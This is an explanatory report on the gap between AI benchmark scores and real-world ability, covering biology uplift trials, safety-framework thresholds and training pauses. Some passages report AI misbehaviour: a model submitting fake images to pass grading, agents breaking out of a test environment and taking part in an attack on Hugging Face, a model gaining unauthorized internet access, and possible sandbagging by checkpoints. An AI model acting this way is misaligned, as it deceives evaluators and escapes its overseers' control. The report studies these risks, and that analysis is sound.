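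The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some rejections were for poor style, but in other cases the code broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

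The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human solutions. The margin of error on the 68% is about 13 points, so the adjusted score in the example could be between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but it is too small to explain the whole gap.

SWE-bench Verified also has flawed tests that reject good solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. OpenAI says such flaws arise partly because people wrote the tests for one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. This seems to have been a minor problem in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at code that had failed the tests on 27 problems and would have accepted it on only one.

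METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises the code after a review, so it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompting might have fixed many of the style problems. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a 60% score on this benchmark did not mean a model could produce usable solutions to 60% of a project's problems without further help. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

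### Paid professional work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 tried to measure professional work more broadly and got very different results. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to create tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The best models' work came close to the professionals' in quality.

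*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the original instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

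Three people judge each piece of AI work, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the human version. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. When the benchmark came out, the best agent, Manus, passed on 6 of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 passed on 4.

The scores probably differ mainly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which suit language models. Their own benchmark has far more design, audio, video and 3D modelling. A model that succeeds on 50% of written tasks and 1% of all others would score about 45% on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are written, and about 6% on one where 10% are.

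The projects in the Remote Labor Index take more than twice as long as those in earlier comparable benchmarks, and one serious fault is enough for a client to reject the work. Graders found that 35.7% of the AI submissions were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted or unusable files. Videos that were far too short were a common failure, such as one that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

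The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they would agree about better work. When nearly all the work is bad, two graders who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

Models have improved very quickly on this benchmark:

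| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's result is more than 16 times the best rate 13 months earlier.

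Not all of this improvement came from the models. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the evaluators ran the July tests with a scaffold in which a second agent inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the test, but its rate would still have been 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

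The better scaffold is a legitimate reason for a higher score, since a business could use one too. But it makes the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% an unreliable measure of how much the models themselves improved. The scaffold's effect also suggests that some early failures came from agents not checking their work.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the evaluators also tried AI graders calibrated on older models. The AI graders ranked the models they assessed roughly correctly, but a developer relying on them would have greatly overestimated how much work each model could do. They inflated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

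Even a rate of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that a model could replace freelancers in general. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team, as well as projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. The results also give little support to the idea behind METR's time horizon, that human working time is a universal measure of difficulty. 新智元 reports that longer projects in the index were not consistently harder for AI, although longer tasks are harder in areas such as programming.

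### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Developers worried that such a model could help someone with no training make a biological weapon, but a written test can't measure whether a novice could carry out the model's instructions.

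Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. At random, they gave 77 of them internet access and the leading AI models, and the other 76 internet access only. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

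Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast from 77 people had been 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the AI group.

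However, AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

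The main comparison was also too small to be good evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish the core tasks, but only four people in one group and five in the other did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied novices using similar models over roughly the same period, but with written and computer-based tests. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

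The two studies' central estimates, 1.4 and 3.4, are far apart, although their ranges of uncertainty overlap slightly. The studies had different participants and tasks, so the difference may not come only from moving from a computer to a laboratory. But the laboratory participants' experience suggests some reasons for the gap. They did well at getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with DNA assembly, where models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Novices couldn't easily spot these mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

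Neither study measured how much the models could help more skilled users. In the written tests, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. But people who used AI more did not do better, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

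One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), cautions that such trials may underestimate what people can eventually do with a model, because users need time to learn and others may build better tools around it. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its result is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but we can't use it to determine how much a late-2026 model would help them.

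### How much AI speeds up its developers' research

Developers especially want to predict how much AI will speed up their own research, because faster research would bring more capable models sooner. They can't easily measure the effect in a trial, since many of their researchers would have to work without AI, so they rely mainly on surveys and measures of output, such as the amount of code their staff produce.

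Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a staff survey in which the typical respondent estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic nevertheless judged that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for not explaining what its fourfold productivity figure meant or how it surveyed employees. The figure could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that the tasks employees did in the past week would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

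A survey by METR (2026) suggests that AI increases workers' speed more than the value of their work. Between February and April, 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed both. The median estimate was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in a tenth of the usual time, even though the project hardly needed one.

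Even the answers about value may be too high. METR reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial in which developers had misjudged their speed, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work.

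Estimates based on output avoid asking people to imagine working without AI, but they have to convert output into value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under a standard economic formula, if researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and code output has grown by a factor M, their overall output has grown by

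U = M^β

This assumes that AI helps only with coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.8.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, such as planning experiments. If code is of little use without more of that other work, researchers would spend less time coding, and they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast. If code can largely replace the other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed would be enough. Kwa found that these effects almost cancel out, with the overall gain staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

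The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the gain would be 1.9-fold, and if they spent 70%, it would be 4.3-fold. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate, after considering such problems, is about 2.5-fold, although others at METR disagree with the analysis.

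Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on compute. Redwood Research suggests that if researchers' output grows by a factor U while compute stays the same, research on better methods speeds up by about U^0.55. It attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up by

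(2/3) × U^0.55 + 1/3

Applying this formula to the three estimates gives:

| Estimate | Gain in researchers' output | Speed-up in AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research's best guess | 1.55 times | about 1.2 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | about 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, taken literally | 4 times | about 1.8 times |

Even the survey figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's judgement that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. The larger disagreement is over how big a productivity gain a doubling would require. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, while Redwood Research's formula implies that a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. The formula's exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

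Records of actual work might eventually narrow the range, but so far they mostly provide upper limits. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of seven of its technical staff that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Epoch AI studied 41 engineers who work on OpenAI's Codex, asking AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the engineers' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Both methods count time saved on work that people might never have done by hand, so a developer can't treat the results as gains in research.

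### When tests understate what models can do

Most of these studies found that scores overstated how useful models were, but models have also achieved things that nobody could have predicted from their scores. GPT-6 Astra solved about 3% of the 68 unsolved mathematical problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Yet in October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

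The models behind these results may have been stronger than the ones the public could test, and their developers could spend far more than the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem. But even without those advantages, a model with a low average score could make major discoveries. If a model can solve 3% of open problems and a developer tries it on 1,000, it should solve about 30, and mathematicians can ignore the failures.

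These discoveries are hard to compare with trial results, which include failures as well as successes. Developers announce the problems their models have solved but seldom say how many the models tried. The proofs show that models can sometimes do original research of great value, but a developer can't infer from them how likely a model is to solve the next problem, or whether it can choose a good problem to work on.

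### Whether the gap is narrowing

The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence that high test scores now translate better into finished work. In October 2025, models that came close to professional quality on GDPval completed almost none of the Index's projects. The best model now completes about two in five. METR estimated that AI slowed down the 16 developers in its first trial by 19% and sped up the 10 who returned for the second by 18%. The later figure probably understates the gain.

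The gap may have narrowed partly because the tests are reaching their limits. If a model already scores 95% on a benchmark, its successors can gain at most five points, so any larger improvement in their practical work will reduce the gap.

Code review gives weak evidence that AI models' benchmark scores have risen faster than their ability in real work. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the share of AI code that maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error.

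There is no comparable later trial of laboratory work. After learning the results of the 2025 trial, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those are small increases, but most of the forecasters had been badly wrong about the first trial.

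## Testing mid-training and deciding when an ability cannot be ruled out

The biology laboratory trial took so long that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer in the middle of a training run may have only days to decide whether to continue, whether to tighten security, and which staff may use the model. The model also keeps changing while the tests run.

### What a checkpoint can show

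A pretraining checkpoint can continue a text, but it can't reliably follow instructions or use tools. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 showed how much post-training can add to a model's abilities, so even a fair test of a base model can be a poor guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

A developer can briefly fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint before testing it, but this doesn't reproduce months of post-training. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, the two shared a pretrained model, and any test of it would have given the same result for both, though they later differed widely in ability.

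Checkpoints from post-training are easier to test because they can already answer questions and use tools. In early 2025, Anthropic ran its tests for dangerous abilities on six checkpoints of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from one with little fine-tuning to the final release candidate. Some developers test a checkpoint close to the finished model, then use automated measurements to check that later training hasn't changed the model much. The Frontier Model Forum describes such techniques as "not yet reliable", so developers make cautious guesses about how much the model's abilities might change after that checkpoint.

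Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested the saved checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. Over the whole run, scores improved. Over shorter periods they kept rising and falling on every kind of task except translation, and larger models were not reliably steadier. For the largest model, the last fifth of the checkpoints (about 100 of them) gave these results:

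| Task | Average score | Standard deviation between checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50.7 | 2.9 |
| Entity linking | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Human exams | 54.7 | 2.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0 | 1.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 26.1 | 0.5 |
| All tasks combined | 47.7 | 0.6 |

If the swings are independent, the difference between two checkpoints on the multiple-choice questions has a standard deviation of 2.9 × √2, or 4.1 points. An eight-point gap could therefore appear without any lasting change in the model. A developer who picked the best of 100 such checkpoints would expect it to score about seven points above the average.

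The combined score is much steadier than the individual task scores because swings on different tasks mostly cancel out. If scores on all the tasks had risen and fallen together, the combined score's standard deviation would have been more than 1.5 points. It was 0.6, about what independent swings would produce. A single checkpoint is therefore a decent guide to the model's average level but a worse guide to any particular ability, which is what safety decisions usually concern.

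Nishida and colleagues reduced the swings by averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints. One version raised the combined score to 48.3 and cut its standard deviation to 0.4. But the averaged model is not the one the developer is training. The study also covers only pretraining and fairly small models, so it is unclear how large the swings are in a frontier model during reinforcement learning.

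Thorough tests are too slow to run on every checkpoint. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can compare a model with its predecessors on automated benchmarks within days. Checking whether a model has a specific skill that experts consider a barrier to serious harm can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. If a training run saves a checkpoint every six hours, it will save 56 more during a two-week test of one checkpoint.

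Developers therefore track measurements that require little compute, such as loss and short benchmarks, throughout the run and test more thoroughly if one of them jumps. An unexpectedly low score can also merit investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Testing for some risks can wait until shortly before release, since an amateur can't misuse a model that only its developer can access. The Forum considers early testing more important for abilities that could cause harm inside the company, such as acting autonomously or deceiving testers, and for abilities that would make a model worth stealing.

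### Rule-in and rule-out tests

A rule-out test is one that nearly any model with the ability would pass, so failing it is good evidence that the ability is absent. Passing a rule-in test is good evidence that the ability is present, because a model would be unlikely to pass without it. For example, written questions about laboratory problems could serve as a rule-out test for the ability to help a novice make a virus, because a model that can't answer them would be a poor guide. A successful trial with novices in a real laboratory would come much closer to ruling the ability in.

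A rule-out test says little once models start passing it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Of models with the ability, 95% would pass the test, but so would 30% of models without it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

(0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 2%

If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 44%

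Failing the test nearly settles the matter, while passing it leaves the developer less certain than before. A rule-in test could help, but these tend to be the slow and expensive ones. (And even a failed test is only as good as the elicitation behind it.)

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't set the limit. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the existing trend.

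METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, relying mainly on evidence from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. An outside evaluator that has run out of hard tasks depends more on what the developer chooses to provide, although 212 scores are far more than METR could have collected in ten days.

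### Thresholds, intervals and margins

To turn test results into decisions, a safety framework needs a threshold, a rule for how often to test, and a margin for error. A threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets alert thresholds, which are test results a model is expected to reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

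The early frameworks put numbers on how often to test. They used effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in method:

| Framework | Test again after effective compute has grown | Or after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | no fixed period |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
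| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of accumulated improvements |

Anthropic's first version also included a sixfold buffer. Its tests were supposed to flag a model while its effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level, so a model whose effective compute grew fourfold between tests should not cross that level unnoticed. Under Anthropic's 2024 version, staff were instead asked to forecast whether further training would change the result before the next round. The 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks leave the timing of tests largely to judgement.

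An outsider could check whether a company had kept to fixed numbers. But the same interval can allow very different amounts of progress. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, it grew by a factor of about 1.8 in six months (2^(6/7)). With the doubling time now at 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 3.2. To keep growth between tests at the earlier level, a developer would have to test about every three months.

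A rule based on effective compute has a different weakness, because the developer has to test a model to find out whether the rule requires testing it. o1 probably took little more compute to train than GPT-4o, so a rule based on ordinary compute would not have required a new test. A rule based on effective compute should have required one, because the new training method improved the model as much as a much larger increase in compute would have. But the developer could learn the size of that improvement only by measuring what o1 could do.

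### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes biological tests including knowledge questions, virology troubleshooting, multi-step agent tasks and red-teaming by outside experts. The model used tools better than earlier models and knew more in some areas, but its results on knowledge relevant to weapons were mixed.

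A trial with human participants influenced the decision most. People without specialist expertise had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42%, or 1.7 times the internet-only score.

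Anthropic considered the Opus 4 result too close to its danger level to rule out the ability, but the trial didn't establish that the model had it. The averages of 25% and 63% each had a margin of 13 points. Combining those margins as if they were independent puts the ratio between the averages at about 1.4 to 4.4. Graders scored written plans, and someone who can write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

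On 22 May, Anthropic released Opus 4 with the Level 3 protections as a precaution, saying it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The protections included tighter security against model theft and filters that block a narrow range of dangerous questions. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary Level 2 protections. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

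The later laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one, so it doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary. Its results also weren't available when Anthropic had to decide. The precaution's drawbacks were fairly small. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of the filters, they raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

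### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because of cases like this. It explained that its models now did so well on quick biology tests that the results were no longer strong evidence of low risk, although they didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies had given ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies ended.

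The new policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic argues for an overall level of risk based on tests, safeguards and experience with earlier models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had tried out this format in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, and judged the risk from Anthropic's models acting on their own to be very low but not negligible. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops an earlier promise not to train models beyond what its safeguards could handle.

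A risk report can use evidence that doesn't fit into a pass or a fail, but it is harder to check than a threshold because the reader has to assess a long argument. The thresholds that remain can also still change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

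In its August report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

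Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

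A safety argument that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model, and someone has to notice when it no longer holds. That requires the kind of upper limit on capabilities that METR had been unable to set for Mythos 5. A finding that "the risk is low" can therefore be correct in July but give little guidance about a model that finishes training in November.

A second review shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with much better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

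### Pausing a training run

In August, OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty with higher stakes. Preliminary tests suggested that its Astra model "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which applies during development as well as after release. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. From 7 August, when it determined that Astra might have critical abilities, it also required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. An inconclusive test result changed how OpenAI trained its models, although the July incident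 makes it impossible to say how much the result alone would have changed.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, for a different reason. On the 20th, a model undergoing tests gained unauthorized access to the internet, which Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes to a configuration error. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models and that an OpenAI employee said all inference for the most capable ones had stopped. Inference means running a model, so this included evaluations. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and tested the system further.

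Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause was a response to something a model had done, not to a capability score. A developer can respond to an incident like that without knowing how capable the model is in general. But a developer that waits for incidents finds out about an ability only after a model has used it. The incident also happened during a test, so testing a strong model partway through training carries risks. And if a developer stops all inference to be safe, it can't learn anything more about the model's abilities until it starts again.

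Companies can look at similar evidence and disagree about how much caution it calls for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, about two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in July.

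### Whether caution can replace precision

The Opus 4 decision suggests a reply to much of the criticism of capability tests. A developer doesn't need to know exactly what a model can do if it adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability. Similarly, under proposed limits on loss, a developer would slow down at an agreed point without knowing which abilities lay beyond it.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the harm it would then cause without safeguards, r the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

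p × r × H > C

Suppose H is 100 and C is 1, in the same invented units, and r is 0.8. The safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above 1.25%. An expert who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore make the same decision, and measuring p better would not change it. If the only adequate safeguard is a long pause, and C is 20, the cutoff rises to 25%. The two experts would then disagree about what to do, and a more precise estimate of p would be very valuable.

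So caution is a good substitute for precision when it causes little disruption, as with a narrow filter on dangerous biology questions, but a much poorer one when deciding whether to stop training. OpenAI writes that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the activity being monitored.

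The main objection is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of tasks, and a checkpoint completes 25%. Even a margin of 25 points could be too small. The checkpoint may have scored 4 points low by chance, better prompts and tools might add 10 points, and post-training might add another 15. The finished model would then complete 54% of the tasks, although each of these errors alone would have fit within the margin.

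The developer could set the margin by adding up the worst case for every source of error. With elicitation gaps as large as the one Naptime revealed in GPT-4 Turbo, nearly every new model would then trigger the safeguards. If the safeguards are cheap, this may be sensible, and the developer could skip the test and protect every frontier model. If they are expensive, the developer would repeatedly have to stop work on harmless models, and a company with competitors would be under pressure to reduce the margin or redefine the threshold.

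A cautious developer also needs stronger safeguards to fall back on. When Anthropic couldn't rule out the Level 3 threshold for Opus 4, it had already been preparing the Level 3 protections and could apply them. A developer that can't rule out the highest threshold in its framework may have no stronger safeguards to add and may only be able to delay. Its tests may not get any better at settling the question in the meantime.

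Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Cotra worries that talk of outside groups "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because companies seldom make claims in a form that anyone could verify. Similarly, outsiders can check a company's margin only if it publishes the test result, the size of the margin and the reasons for it, rather than announcing only that it has been cautious. They can then compare the margin with what the model turned out to be able to do, and tell whether it was far too small or several times larger than necessary.
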